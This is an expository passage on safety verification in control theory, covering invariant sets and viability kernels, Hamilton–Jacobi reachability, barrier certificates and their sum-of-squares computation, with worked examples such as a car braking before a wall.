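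They work backwards from the final time. First they shrink the target so that no disturbance can push a state in the smaller target out of the original one. Then they find all the states from which some input reaches the smaller target. For a constraint set that does not change with time, one pass of the method replaces a set Z with

R(Z) = the states x in Z for which some permitted u keeps the next state in Z for every possible w

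(This R is unrelated to the regulation map.) After n passes, the remaining states are those from which the controller can satisfy the constraint for n steps.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the analysis to infinite time. He showed that a set Z is controlled invariant exactly when R(Z) = Z, meaning that a pass deletes nothing from Z. He also showed that if a rule that changes over time can keep the state in a set forever, so can a fixed rule u = k(x).

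Take the unstable system x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and the constraint |x| ≤ 3, without disturbances. The best input pushes the state towards zero as hard as possible, so the smallest possible next distance from zero is 2|x| − 1, or zero if that is negative. If the current set is |x| ≤ c with c ≥ 1, a state survives the pass when 2|x| − 1 ≤ c, and the new bound is (c + 1)/2. The bounds run

3, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, …

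After n passes the bound is 1 + 2/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. The kernel is |x| ≤ 1, because the input u = −x keeps any such state fixed.

The test R(Z) = Z therefore never succeeds, and stopping the iteration early gives a set that is not controlled invariant. After ten passes, for example, the bound is about 1.002, so the set still contains x = 1.001. From there the distance to 1 at least doubles at every step, even under the strongest input, and the state violates |x| ≤ 3 by the eleventh step. The remaining set always contains the kernel, so every deleted state is unsafe, but the states that remain are only guaranteed a limited number of safe steps.

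Working outwards avoids this problem. The procedure starts with a small set that is already controlled invariant and adds the states from which some input leads into it. The enlarged set is also controlled invariant, since the controller can enter the smaller set in one step and stay there. In the example, the rule u = −1.5x turns the system into x⁺ = 0.5x and respects the limit on u when |x| ≤ 2/3. Starting from this set, the bounds on |x| are 2/3, 5/6, 11/12 and so on. They also approach 1 without reaching it, but every set along the way is safe to use.

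Disturbances can shrink the kernel or even empty it. With x⁺ = 2x + u + w and |w| ≤ 0.25, each pass keeps the states that satisfy 2|x| − 1 + 0.25 ≤ c, where c is the current bound, and the bounds approach 0.75. For a general limit |w| ≤ m, the kernel is |x| ≤ 1 − m as long as m is at most 0.5. With m = 0.6, the bounds are 3, 1.7, 1.05, 0.725 and 0.5625. The next pass removes every remaining state, because the interval is now shorter than the range of the disturbance and no input can guarantee that the next state lands in it.

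### Why compactness matters

In the example without disturbances, the kernel is the intersection of all the sets |x| ≤ 1 + 2/2ⁿ. Bertsekas showed that in other cases the intersection can contain states outside the kernel. This happens in the same example if the input must satisfy |u| < 1 instead of |u| ≤ 1. After n passes the remaining set is |x| < 1 + 2/2ⁿ, and x = 1 belongs to every one of these sets because, for any number of steps, an input close enough to −1 keeps the state within bounds that long. But the next state is always slightly above 1, and the excess then at least doubles at each step, so the state eventually exceeds the bounds. The state x = 1 is therefore outside the kernel, which is |x| < 1.

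Bertsekas proved that compactness rules this out. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. Each pass gives a set of pairs (x, u), where x is a state that survives the pass and u is an input that lets it survive. Bertsekas showed that if these sets are compact and nonempty from some pass onwards, the intersection of the sets of surviving states is the kernel. For systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, it suffices that f is continuous, the constraint set and the input set are compact, and neither the input set nor the disturbance set depends on the state.

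The proof takes a state x that survives every pass. For each n, some input uₙ permits n safe steps. By compactness, some of these inputs accumulate at a permitted input u, and this single input permits n safe steps for every n. In the example, the inputs for x = 1 accumulate at −1, which is permitted under the constraint |u| ≤ 1 but not under |u| < 1.

The same condition affects whether the kernel is closed. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) lists conditions that guarantee a closed kernel in discrete time, including that the permitted pairs (x, u) form a closed set. The strict limit |u| < 1 violates this condition, and the kernel |x| < 1 is not closed because it excludes its endpoints.

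Bertsekas's theorem also shows that the remaining sets eventually fit inside any open set that contains the kernel. Enough passes therefore approximate the kernel from outside as closely as desired, though the theorem does not give the number of passes needed. The deletion ends after finitely many passes if the system has finitely many states and inputs, which Bertsekas notes is the case in any computer solution. But rounding a continuous state to a finite grid changes the system, so the result applies to the original system only if one accounts for the rounding error, for instance by treating it as a disturbance.

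### Polyhedra and ellipsoids

A computer can run the deletion only if each set has a finite description. Bertsekas and Rhodes found one for linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Gw. If the constraint and input sets are convex polyhedra, the set left after each step is also a polyhedron and can be described by a list of linear inequalities. The disturbance set does not have to be convex.

For the car, suppose that the driver chooses a new acceleration once per second, and allow the car to reverse so that the model stays linear. If u is constant for one second, then

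d⁺ = d − v − u/2 and v⁺ = v + u

Full braking leaves the largest gap and the lowest speed after each second. After k seconds of it, the gap is d − kv + 2.5k², so the k-th pass adds the inequality

d ≥ kv − 2.5k²

If the speed is limited to 25 m/s in either direction, the first five passes add d ≥ v − 2.5, d ≥ 2v − 10, d ≥ 3v − 22.5, d ≥ 4v − 40 and d ≥ 5v − 62.5. The sixth pass deletes nothing, because its inequality would remove states only above 27.5 m/s, so the deletion has found the exact kernel of the sampled model. The kernel's five sloping edges are tangents to the curve d = v²/10, and the fourth gives the familiar 40 m at 20 m/s.

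Between two points of tangency, the polyhedron extends slightly beyond the set of states from which the real car can stop in time. At 17.5 m/s it includes a gap of 30 m, but the car needs 30.6 m to stop. Under full braking from that state, the gap in the model is zero after three seconds and again after four, but in between the car is up to 0.6 m inside the wall. The discrete-time guarantee covers only the sampled moments, so the designer must add a margin for the motion between them.

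In general, the number of inequalities can grow with every pass, and the deletion may never end. In 1991 Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan showed that the problem is easier with a fixed linear controller. For a stable linear system x⁺ = Ax, they studied the set of all starting states from which certain outputs stay within bounds forever. If the bounds form a compact set with zero in its interior, and the outputs determine the state over time, finitely many inequalities describe the whole set. Linear programming can detect when further inequalities are redundant. Because the controller is fixed in advance, the set is usually smaller than the kernel. In the example x⁺ = 2x + u, the rule u = −1.5x gives |x| ≤ 2/3, while the kernel is |x| ≤ 1.

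Ellipsoids need even less storage. An ellipsoid centred at the origin in ten dimensions takes 55 numbers, however complicated the constraints. For linear systems with ellipsoidal limits on the input and the disturbance, Bertsekas gave a matrix recursion that produces an invariant ellipsoid and a linear controller that keeps the state inside it. The method works if some linear controller can stabilize the system and the input limits are wide enough. But an ellipsoid usually cannot fill a kernel that has flat sides and corners. Blanchini's 1999 survey covers both ellipsoids and polyhedra, and the choice between them depends largely on whether accuracy or simplicity matters more.

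### Terminal sets in predictive control

Invariant sets also solve a problem in model predictive control, where the controller plans several inputs ahead, applies only the first and then plans again from the new state. A plan that satisfies the constraints for a few steps can still lead to a state from which no plan can satisfy them.

Suppose a controller for x⁺ = 2x + u plans two steps ahead and only requires |x| ≤ 3. At x = 1.4 it finds a plan that leads to 1.8 and then 2.6. It applies the first input and arrives at 1.8. From there even the best plan leads to 2.6 and then 4.2, so no plan keeps |x| ≤ 3.

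The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. In the example, the terminal set can be |x| ≤ 2/3, where the rule u = −1.5x keeps the state inside. If the controller has a permitted plan now, it can form another at the next step by following the rest of the old plan and then applying the rule once, so by induction it always has a plan. A two-step controller with this terminal set rejects x = 1.4 at the outset and accepts exactly the states with |x| ≤ 11/12. With longer plans, the controller accepts more states, but none outside the kernel. If there are disturbances, the plan must also leave room for every possible w.

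### A value function for the kernel

In continuous time one can lengthen the time horizon gradually instead of counting passes. Take a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the constraint set, such as h = d for the car. For a horizon of T seconds, define

V(x, T) = max over inputs of the minimum of h(x(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T

V is the largest minimum of h that any control can achieve over the horizon T. For the car, it is the smallest gap within T seconds if the driver brakes as hard as possible. From 60 m at 20 m/s, V is 42.5 m for T = 1, 30 m for T = 2, 22.5 m for T = 3 and 20 m for T = 4. For longer horizons it stays at 20 m because the car has stopped.

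V(x, T) never increases as T grows. If the assumptions of the viability theorem hold and h is continuous, the kernel is the set of states where the limit V(x) is nonnegative. For the car, V = d − v²/(2a). V(x) also gives the safety margin, which the kernel alone does not.

The values obey an equation that follows from splitting the horizon. The worst value of h over T seconds is the smaller of its worst value during the first s seconds and its worst value afterwards. For a short s this gives, approximately,

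V(x, T) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(x + s·f(x, u), T − s) }

Letting s shrink to zero leads to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

∂V/∂T = min{ 0, max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) }, with V(x, 0) = h(x)

If some input keeps V from falling along the motion, the maximum over u is at least zero, and lengthening the horizon does not lower V. Otherwise V falls as the horizon grows, at the slowest rate the controller can achieve. With a disturbance w, the maximum over u becomes a maximum over u of the minimum over w.

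The outer minimum with zero stops V from rising as the horizon grows. Without it, a car that drove into the wall and reversed out would count as safe. The lecture slides *Introduction to Reachability to Share* use the same technique for reaching a target, so that a trajectory counts as having reached the target even if it later leaves.

The car's values satisfy the equation. While T < v/a, the car is still braking and V = d − vT + aT²/2, so ∂V/∂T = −v + aT. The gradient of V is (1, −T), which gives ∇V·f = −v − uT. This is largest at u = −a, where it equals −v + aT. That value is negative, so the two sides of the equation agree. Once T reaches v/a, the car has stopped and V no longer changes with T. With a = 5 and T = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the condition V ≥ 0 gives the five inequalities from the polyhedral method.

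The solution also provides a controller, since on the boundary of the kernel an input that maximizes ∇V·f keeps V from falling. But V may have no gradient at some states. A car heading straight for a pillar may do equally well by swerving left or right, and V has a kink there. A weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, allows for such kinks.

Much of the literature describes the unsafe states instead. The tutorial *HJ reachability* defines the avoid set as the states from which every control leads to a forbidden target, and calls it the inevitable collision set if the target represents a collision. Researchers usually distinguish a reachable set, the states from which a trajectory is in the target at exactly time T, from a reachable tube, the states from which it enters the target at some time up to T. Safety requires the tube, because a trajectory that enters the target and leaves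 before T is still unsafe. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution*, proposes the term "robust controlled" for problems with adversarial inputs, by analogy with robust controlled invariant sets.

### The cost of a grid

Most Hamilton–Jacobi equations have no formula for a solution, so engineers usually store V on a grid of states and update it in small time steps. This works for nonlinear systems and kernels of almost any shape. But with 100 grid points per state variable, n variables require 100ⁿ points. At eight bytes per value, the memory needed for one copy of V is:

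| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes |

The car at the wall has two state variables. A standard model of a small drone with four rotors has twelve, for its position, orientation and the rates at which they change. Storing V for the drone on a grid with only 20 points per variable would take about 33,000 terabytes. In six dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 64. Standard explicit methods must also halve the time step, so the work grows by a factor of 128. The computed V is still approximate, and a small positive value proves nothing unless one can bound the numerical error.

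A safety proof does not need the whole kernel. The gentle driver's set covers only part of the car's kernel, but it was enough to prove that driver safe. If a drone starts only from a small region, a modest invariant set containing it is enough, and a function with a few dozen coefficients may be able to describe that set.

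## Barrier certificates: separating trajectories from unsafe states

Applying Nagumo's theorem requires a set to test, but an engineer who wants to prove a system safe usually starts with two other sets: the states in which the system may begin and the unsafe states it must never reach. In 2003 Stephen Prajna proposed searching for a function that separates the two. He called it a barrier certificate and first used it to show that a model could not have produced certain measurements. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned the idea into a general method for proving safety.

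The method works with any invariant set that contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), contrasts this with methods that look for the smallest invariant set around the initial states. A computer can only search among sets with short descriptions, such as those defined by a polynomial of limited degree. The smallest invariant set of this kind may be hard to find, and it may overlap the unsafe states even when a larger set with a different shape avoids them.

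### Three conditions on a function

Consider a system x′ = f(x, w), where the disturbance w can take any value in a set W and can change arbitrarily fast. Let X be the region of states under study. A differentiable function B proves the system safe if

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x

∇B(x)·f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every x in X and every w in W

The third condition means that B′ ≤ 0 everywhere in X, whatever the disturbance.

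To prove this, suppose a trajectory starts in an initial state, stays in X and reaches an unsafe state at time T. Then B is at most zero at time 0 and positive at time T. By the mean value theorem, B′ must be positive at some moment in between, which contradicts the third condition. If w jumps, the same argument applies between the jumps.

The proof covers only trajectories that stay in X. A trajectory that left X and came back could still reach an unsafe state, so X must be large enough to rule this out.

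For the gentle driver, we can take B = 5v − d, which stays constant along every trajectory. It is at most zero on the initial states, where d ≥ 5v, and positive on the unsafe states, where d < 0 and v ≥ 0. If wind adds a disturbance w, so that v′ = −0.2v + w, then B′ = 5w. The certificate therefore works in any headwind (w ≤ 0) but fails in a tailwind. It should fail there, because a steady tailwind adding 0.5 m/s² would keep the car rolling at about 2.5 m/s until it hit the wall.

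Each condition is linear in B, so if two functions satisfy all three, any weighted average of them does too. This makes the set of certificates convex, and semidefinite programming can search it efficiently when the dynamics, the sets and B are all polynomial. The disadvantage, as with Lyapunov functions, is that B can never increase along a trajectory, even deep inside the safe region.

### An oscillator with an uncertain parameter

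If the disturbance is an unknown constant p, one can let the certificate depend on it and search for a function B(x, p). Prajna and Jadbabaie did this in their first example:

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −x₁ + (p/3)·x₁³ − x₂

This describes a weight on a spring that weakens as it stretches, with friction. The constant p lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight's initial state lies in the disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states form the disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1).

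For p = 1, the weight can rest at the origin, which is stable, or at (±√3, 0), where even a tiny push in most directions drives it away. The unstable point at about (1.73, 0) lies in the starting disc. A weight's distance from this point grows roughly like e^t, so a weight that starts a millionth of a unit away typically takes about 14 units of time to move one unit away, and one that starts closer takes longer. Whenever a computation of reachable states stops, some trajectories will therefore have barely moved. Prajna and Jadbabaie conclude that no such computation over a finite time can settle the question exactly.

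A certificate has no time limit. They found a polynomial B(x, p) of degree four, linear in p, that satisfies the three conditions for every p in the range. For p = 1, Prajna gives an explicit certificate:

B = −13 + 7x₁² + 16x₂² − 6x₁²x₂² − (7/6)x₁⁴ − 3x₁x₂³ + 12x₁x₂ − 4x₁³x₂

B is about −3.2 at the centre of the starting disc and about 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe disc. Because −B′ is a sum of squared polynomials, B never increases.

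### Systems that jump between modes

A hybrid system flows continuously within modes and jumps between them, like a heater that a thermostat switches on and off. Prajna and Jadbabaie give each mode m its own function Bₘ, which must satisfy the earlier conditions for the states that the system can have in that mode. They add a condition for every possible jump from a state x in mode m to a state x⁺ in mode n:

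if Bₘ(x) ≤ 0, then Bₙ(x⁺) ≤ 0

The function for the current mode is at most zero at the start, and neither flows nor jumps can make it positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The functions that satisfy this jump condition do not form a convex set. A stronger condition restores convexity:

Bₙ(x⁺) ≤ σ·Bₘ(x)

The user fixes σ ≥ 0 in advance for each pair of modes. With σ = 0, every jump must land where Bₙ ≤ 0, even if it starts from a state the system never reaches. With σ = 1, the certificate's value must not increase at a jump.

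Suppose a car starts at a speed v of at most 20 m/s, coasts until its distance d from a wall is 50 m, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The certificate for coasting is B₁ = v − 20, which is constant because the speed is. The certificate for braking is B₂ = v²/10 − d, which is also constant and is positive whenever d < 0. When braking begins, d = 50 and v ≤ 20, so B₂ ≤ 40 − 50 = −10. B₂ therefore stays negative, and the car never hits the wall.

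The convex version must hold at every speed the model allows, say from 0 to 25 m/s. It requires v²/10 − 50 ≤ σ(v − 20). This fails above about 22.4 m/s for σ = 0 and above about 23.0 m/s for σ = 1, but it holds over the whole range for σ = 2.5. With the functions B₁ and B₂ fixed, the proof therefore depends on the choice of σ. (Multiplying B₁ by 2.5 and taking σ = 1 would work equally well.)

A later journal article, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), also uses certificates to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

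### Checking B′ only where B = 0

Prajna and Jadbabaie also wanted to allow functions that rise inside the safe region, so their Theorem 1 keeps the first two conditions but requires B′ ≤ 0 only where B = 0. They argue that B then cannot become positive along a trajectory.

The theorem is false as stated. The earlier example of x′ = 1 with h = −x³, or B = x³ in the notation of certificates, is a counterexample. If the initial state is −1 and the unsafe state is 1, every condition holds, because B′ is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. But the trajectory passes through 0 and reaches the unsafe state at t = 2.

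In a footnote to *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018) point out that the condition is unsound in degenerate cases. They also found the same condition repeated in a later overview of verification methods.

The theorem can also fail when the gradient of B is never zero. An example is B = x with the earlier equation x′ = √|x|, whose right-hand side is not Lipschitz at 0. A corrected theorem must rule out both kinds of failure.

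In his thesis, Prajna requires the strict inequality B′ < 0 wherever B = 0, much as Nagumo did in Theorem 3. This excludes both examples, since B′ is zero at the crossing point in each. It also excludes any boundary state where ∇B = 0, because B′ is zero there too. But like Theorem 3, it also excludes the gentle driver's certificate.

**A regular boundary.** One can keep the condition B′ ≤ 0 where B = 0 and also require a regular boundary and a locally Lipschitz f. Nagumo's theorem then applies if X is the whole space. *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* (Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer, 2015) includes this among the sound rules for proving invariance. The rule allows the gentle driver's certificate but requires checking the gradient on the whole boundary.

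**A condition beyond the boundary.** The third repair requires

B′ ≤ −λB

throughout X, where the multiplier λ may depend on the state and the disturbance but must stay bounded along every trajectory over any finite time. Let Λ(t) be the integral of λ along a trajectory from time 0 to t. Then

(B·e^Λ)′ = (B′ + λB)·e^Λ ≤ 0

so B·e^Λ never increases. It is at most zero at the start and therefore stays at most zero. Since e^Λ is positive, B stays at most zero as well. In effect, the proof compares B with a solution of b′ = −λb, which cannot cross zero. The proof needs neither a Lipschitz f nor a nonzero gradient. It also suffices to impose the inequality in a thin layer just outside the boundary, where 0 < B < ε, because a trajectory would have to cross this layer to escape.

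The bound on λ is essential. For B = x³ and x′ = 1, the inequality at x > 0 is 3x² ≤ −λx³, or λ ≤ −3/x, and no bounded λ satisfies it as x approaches 0. The same is true for B = x and x′ = √|x|, where the inequality requires λ ≤ −1/√x.

The third repair is nearly as general as the second. Suppose the boundary is bounded and regular, and f and ∇B are Lipschitz near it. Then, just outside the boundary, B′ is at most a constant multiple of the distance to the boundary, and that distance is at most a constant multiple of B. A bounded multiplier therefore exists in a thin layer outside the boundary.

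The error in Theorem 1 did not affect how Prajna and Jadbabaie computed their certificates. Their computational form of the condition includes a term λB, where the multiplier λ is a polynomial, and so enforces B′ ≤ −λB throughout the region. A polynomial is bounded on any bounded set, so this is the third repair. In one example, they wanted to prove that a variable never exceeds 5 in absolute value in a hybrid system whose controller switches on and off. With λ = 0, they could prove it only for disturbances up to 0.005. When they also searched for λ by computer, they could prove it for disturbances up to 1.

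Polynomial systems without disturbances also have an exact test, which Liu, Zhan and Zhao developed and Ghorbal and colleagues describe. If B and B′ are both zero at a point, the test checks higher derivatives of B along the motion, in order, until it finds one that is not zero. The sign of that derivative determines whether B becomes positive. For B = x³ and x′ = 1, the first nonzero derivative at x = 0 is the third, which is 6, so the trajectory leaves the set. The number of derivatives to check is finite and computable. The test can decide whether a given polynomial set is invariant, but Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical for finding new sets because the algorithms take too long.

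### Comparison systems

In 2013, Kong and colleagues proposed using a constant λ, under the name exponential-type certificates. For a fixed λ, the inequality B′ ≤ −λB is linear in B, so the certificates again form a convex set. If λ is positive, B may rise inside the safe region, though ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and must fall outside it. If λ is negative, B must fall inside the region but may rise outside it. If λ = 0, the condition is the original B′ ≤ 0.

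The freedom to choose λ can make a certificate much simpler. Suppose that the water level in a tank follows x′ = 2 − x, starting at 0, and the tank overflows at 3 m. The function B = x − 2.5 works with λ = 1, because B′ = 2 − x is less than −B = 2.5 − x. With λ = 0, however, B must fall until the level reaches 2 and rise beyond it. No polynomial of degree three or less can do this and also satisfy B(0) ≤ 0 and B(3) > 0. One of degree four can:

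B = x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 − 1

A function that satisfies the condition for λ = 0 may fail it for a particular nonzero λ, so a user may have to try several values. Sogokon and colleagues report that the choice of λ strongly affects which certificates the solver finds.

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, allow a nonlinear function ψ on the right-hand side:

B′ ≤ ψ(B)

They require that solutions of b′ = ψ(b) that start at or below zero never become positive. For a locally Lipschitz ψ, this means ψ(0) ≤ 0. Sogokon and colleagues observe that all these conditions compare B with the solutions of a scalar equation, as Nagumo's Theorem 7 does. They call b′ = ψ(b) the comparison system.

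To show the benefit of a nonlinear ψ, Dai and colleagues use the system

x₁′ = x₁² − 2x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₁ + x₂² − 2x₂

which starts within 0.1 of the origin and must stay within 0.5. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04 satisfies their condition with ψ(b) = −b + 2b². They prove that no exponential-type certificate of degree two or less exists, because cubic terms violate the inequality far from the origin.

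But this advantage disappears if X is the disc of radius 0.5 instead of the whole plane. A trajectory has to reach the edge of the disc before it can leave, so a proof inside the disc is enough. At distance r from the origin, B′ is at most −2r²(1 − r), which is never positive in the disc, so the same B works with λ = 0. In the tank example, by contrast, λ = 0 still requires degree four even when X is limited to levels between 0 and 3.

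Dai and colleagues present their relaxation as preserving convexity, while Sogokon and colleagues write that the certificates will not form a convex set. Whether the set is convex depends on ψ. If B₁ and B₂ both satisfy the inequality, the rate of change of their average is at most the average of ψ(B₁) and ψ(B₂). For a concave ψ, this is at most ψ of the average, so the average is also a certificate. The function −b + 2b² is not concave, so the average of two of its certificates may not be a certificate. Dai and colleagues say that a larger coefficient on b² allows more expressive certificates, but convexity is guaranteed only when this coefficient is zero or negative.

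### Several functions at once

Sogokon and colleagues replace the single function with a list B = (B₁, …, Bₘ) and require

B′ ≤ AB

in each component, where A is a fixed matrix whose entries off the diagonal are nonnegative. All the functions must be at most zero on the initial states, and one chosen function must be positive on all unsafe states. The comparison system is now b′ = Ab, with solution b(t) = e^(At)·b(0). The entries of e^(At) are nonnegative because of the condition on A, so if every component of b starts at or below zero, every component stays there. A comparison theorem shows that B stays below b, and the system is safe.

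The system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₁ starts with both variables at most zero, and its unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0. As long as both variables are at most zero, neither can increase. The functions B₁ = x₁ and B₂ = x₂ express this through B′ = AB, where A has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. But the set x₁ ≤ 0 is not invariant on its own, since the trajectory from (−1, 2) soon crosses x₁ = 0.

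No single polynomial B can prove this system safe under the conditions B′ ≤ 0 or B′ ≤ −λB. Points with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 are initial states, so B ≤ 0 there, but unsafe states, where B > 0, lie arbitrarily close to each of them. By continuity B is zero on this half-line, and a polynomial that is zero on a half-line is zero on the whole line. So B is also zero at (0, 1), from which the system immediately enters the unsafe region. The system therefore leaves the set B ≤ 0, which is a contradiction because both conditions imply that this set is invariant.

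One can always combine the functions of a vector certificate into a single function g with g′ ≤ μg for some number μ, but g may not separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. In the example, g = x₁ + x₂ and μ = 1, but the unsafe state (1, −2) has g = −1, so g is not a certificate.

The user has to choose A in advance, and Sogokon and colleagues have no general rule for doing so. They recommend trying a single function first and adding more only if the search fails.

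The table lists the sound conditions and whether their certificates form a convex set.

| Condition | Where it must hold | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| B′ ≤ 0 | Throughout X | Yes |
| B′ ≤ −λB, with λ a fixed number | Throughout X | Yes |
| B′ ≤ ψ(B), with ψ fixed and ψ(0) ≤ 0 | Throughout X | Guaranteed if ψ is concave |
| B′ ≤ AB for several functions, with A fixed | Throughout X | Yes, if one chosen function is positive on all unsafe states |
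| B′ ≤ −λB, with λ an unknown bounded function | Throughout X | Not in general |
| B′ < 0 | Where B = 0 | Not in general |
| B′ ≤ 0, with ∇B nonzero and f locally Lipschitz | Where B = 0 | Not in general |

The first condition is a special case of the second, which is a special case of both the third and the fourth. Every condition on a single function B proves that the set B ≤ 0 is invariant, so a weaker condition helps mainly by making a suitable B easier to compute, often with a lower degree. Vector certificates, by contrast, can prove that several functions all stay at or below zero even when no single one of them defines an invariant set.

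André Platzer and Edmund Clarke describe richer sets differently, using differential invariants, which are logical formulas that combine polynomial equations and inequalities with "and" and "or". According to Ghorbal and colleagues, such a formula is checked by differentiating both sides of every equation and inequality and requiring the results to hold everywhere. For the formula B ≤ 0, this is the original condition B′ ≤ 0.

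The rule requires every part to pass the test, even when "or" joins the parts. For example, let x′ = 1 and consider the set where x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1. The part x ≥ 1 passes because x is increasing, but the part x ≤ 0 fails, so the rule rejects the formula. This is correct because a state that starts at −1 leaves the set when it passes 0.

If a differential invariant consists only of inequalities Bᵢ ≤ 0 joined by "and", it is a vector certificate with A = 0. Other matrices can prove more, as the example x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₁ shows, because its rates of change are not negative everywhere. But differential invariants can also describe sets with "or", which vector certificates cannot do directly. Platzer's method also allows differential cuts, where one proves an invariant and then assumes it when proving the next. In their combined certificates, Dai and colleagues similarly prove that one function stays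 at most zero, then use this to relax the condition on a second function, which separates the trajectories from the unsafe states.

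## Computing certificates with sums of squares

Each condition on a barrier certificate is an inequality that must hold at infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check it state by state. If the dynamics, the sets and B are all polynomial, each condition requires some polynomial never to be negative. Deciding this is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient for all polynomials. It is easier to look for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, p₁² + … + pₖ², which proves that it is never negative. Semidefinite programming can search for the squares efficiently. Parrilo developed this approach for control problems in his doctoral thesis of 2000.

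### From squares to matrices

One of Parrilo's examples is

F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴

To look for squares, we list the monomials of half the degree of F, z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂), and write F as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix called a Gram matrix. Many choices of Q work, because x₁² · x₂² = (x₁x₂)². For every number t, the matrix with rows (2, −t, 1), (−t, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2t − 1) gives F.

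A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z, including vectors that no choice of x₁ and x₂ produces. Such a matrix has a factorization Q = LᵀL, so F is the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz. Conversely, every sum of squares has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix. In the example t = 0 fails, because it puts −1 on the diagonal, but every t from about 0.77 to 3 works. For t = 1,

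F = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₁² + x₁x₂)² + 4x₂⁴

The search for t is a semidefinite program, a problem in which the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite. The problem is convex because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. The unknowns can also include coefficients of B, as long as they enter linearly.

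Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is the Motzkin polynomial,

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²

The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², is never negative because the average of its first three terms is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Parrilo notes that adding a constant, however large, does not make it a sum of squares. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1 does, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. He was unsure how much the gap between nonnegative polynomials and sums of squares matters in practice, since most positivity proofs in control construct a sum of squares anyway.

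### A certificate worked by hand

The conditions on B apply only in certain regions. Suppose that p must be nonnegative wherever g ≥ 0. It is enough to find a sum of squares σ, called a multiplier, for which

p − σg is a sum of squares

Wherever g ≥ 0, this gives p ≥ σg ≥ 0. For a region defined by an equation g = 0, the multiplier σ can be any polynomial, because σg = 0 there.

Consider the system

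x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂

The system starts in the disc of radius 1/2 around the origin, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 2. Three identities show that the function B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is a certificate.

For the initial states, g = 1/4 − x₁² − x₂². With the multiplier 1,

−B − g = 3/4

so B is at most −3/4 on the starting disc. For the unsafe states, g = x₁ − 2. With the multiplier 4,

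B − 4(x₁ − 2) = (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² + 3

so B is at least 3 there. The terms with x₁x₂ cancel in the rate of change of B, which leaves

−B′ = 2(x₁² + x₂²)

This is a sum of squares, so B never increases. Anyone can verify the proof by multiplying out the brackets.

A computer could find these numbers by treating c in B = x₁² + x₂² − c as unknown, along with a constant multiplier σ for the unsafe set. With z = (1, x₁, x₂), the Gram matrix of B − σ(x₁ − 2) has rows (2σ − c, −σ/2, 0), (−σ/2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It is positive semidefinite exactly when c ≤ 2σ − σ²/4. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 4 at σ = 4, but c = 4 is not allowed because B would be zero at the unsafe state (2, 0). The initial states require c ≥ 1/4, so any c from 1/4 up to but not including 4 gives a certificate. Solvers usually enforce strict positivity by requiring B ≥ ε on the unsafe set for some small ε > 0.

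### When unknowns multiply each other

The weaker condition B′ ≤ −λB requires −B′ − λB, minus the multiplier terms for the region, to be a sum of squares. This requirement is linear in B when λ is fixed. If λ is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of B, and the requirement becomes bilinear, meaning linear in either group of unknowns when the other is fixed. Bilinear conditions need not be convex. For example, bℓ ≥ 1 holds at b = ℓ = 1 and at b = ℓ = −1, but not at the midpoint, b = ℓ = 0.

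Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore alternate between the two groups. They start with a small disturbance, fix λ, usually at zero, and search for B. Then they fix this B, allow a larger disturbance and search for λ. They fix the new λ, enlarge the disturbance again and search for a new B. Each step is a semidefinite program. They treat the multipliers in a hybrid system's jump conditions the same way.

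Their Example 2 is the earlier hybrid system with a switching controller, where |x₁| must never exceed 5. It has three state variables and starts within 0.1 of the origin, with the controller off. The controller switches on when x₁² + 0.01x₂² + 0.01x₃² is between 0.99 and 1.01, and off when x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is between 0.03 and 0.05. A disturbance acts on x₃. With certificates of degree four, the search took three steps:

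| Step | Fixed | Found | Verified disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ = 0 | B | ±0.005 |
| 2 | B | λ | ±0.625 |
| 3 | λ | B | ±1 |

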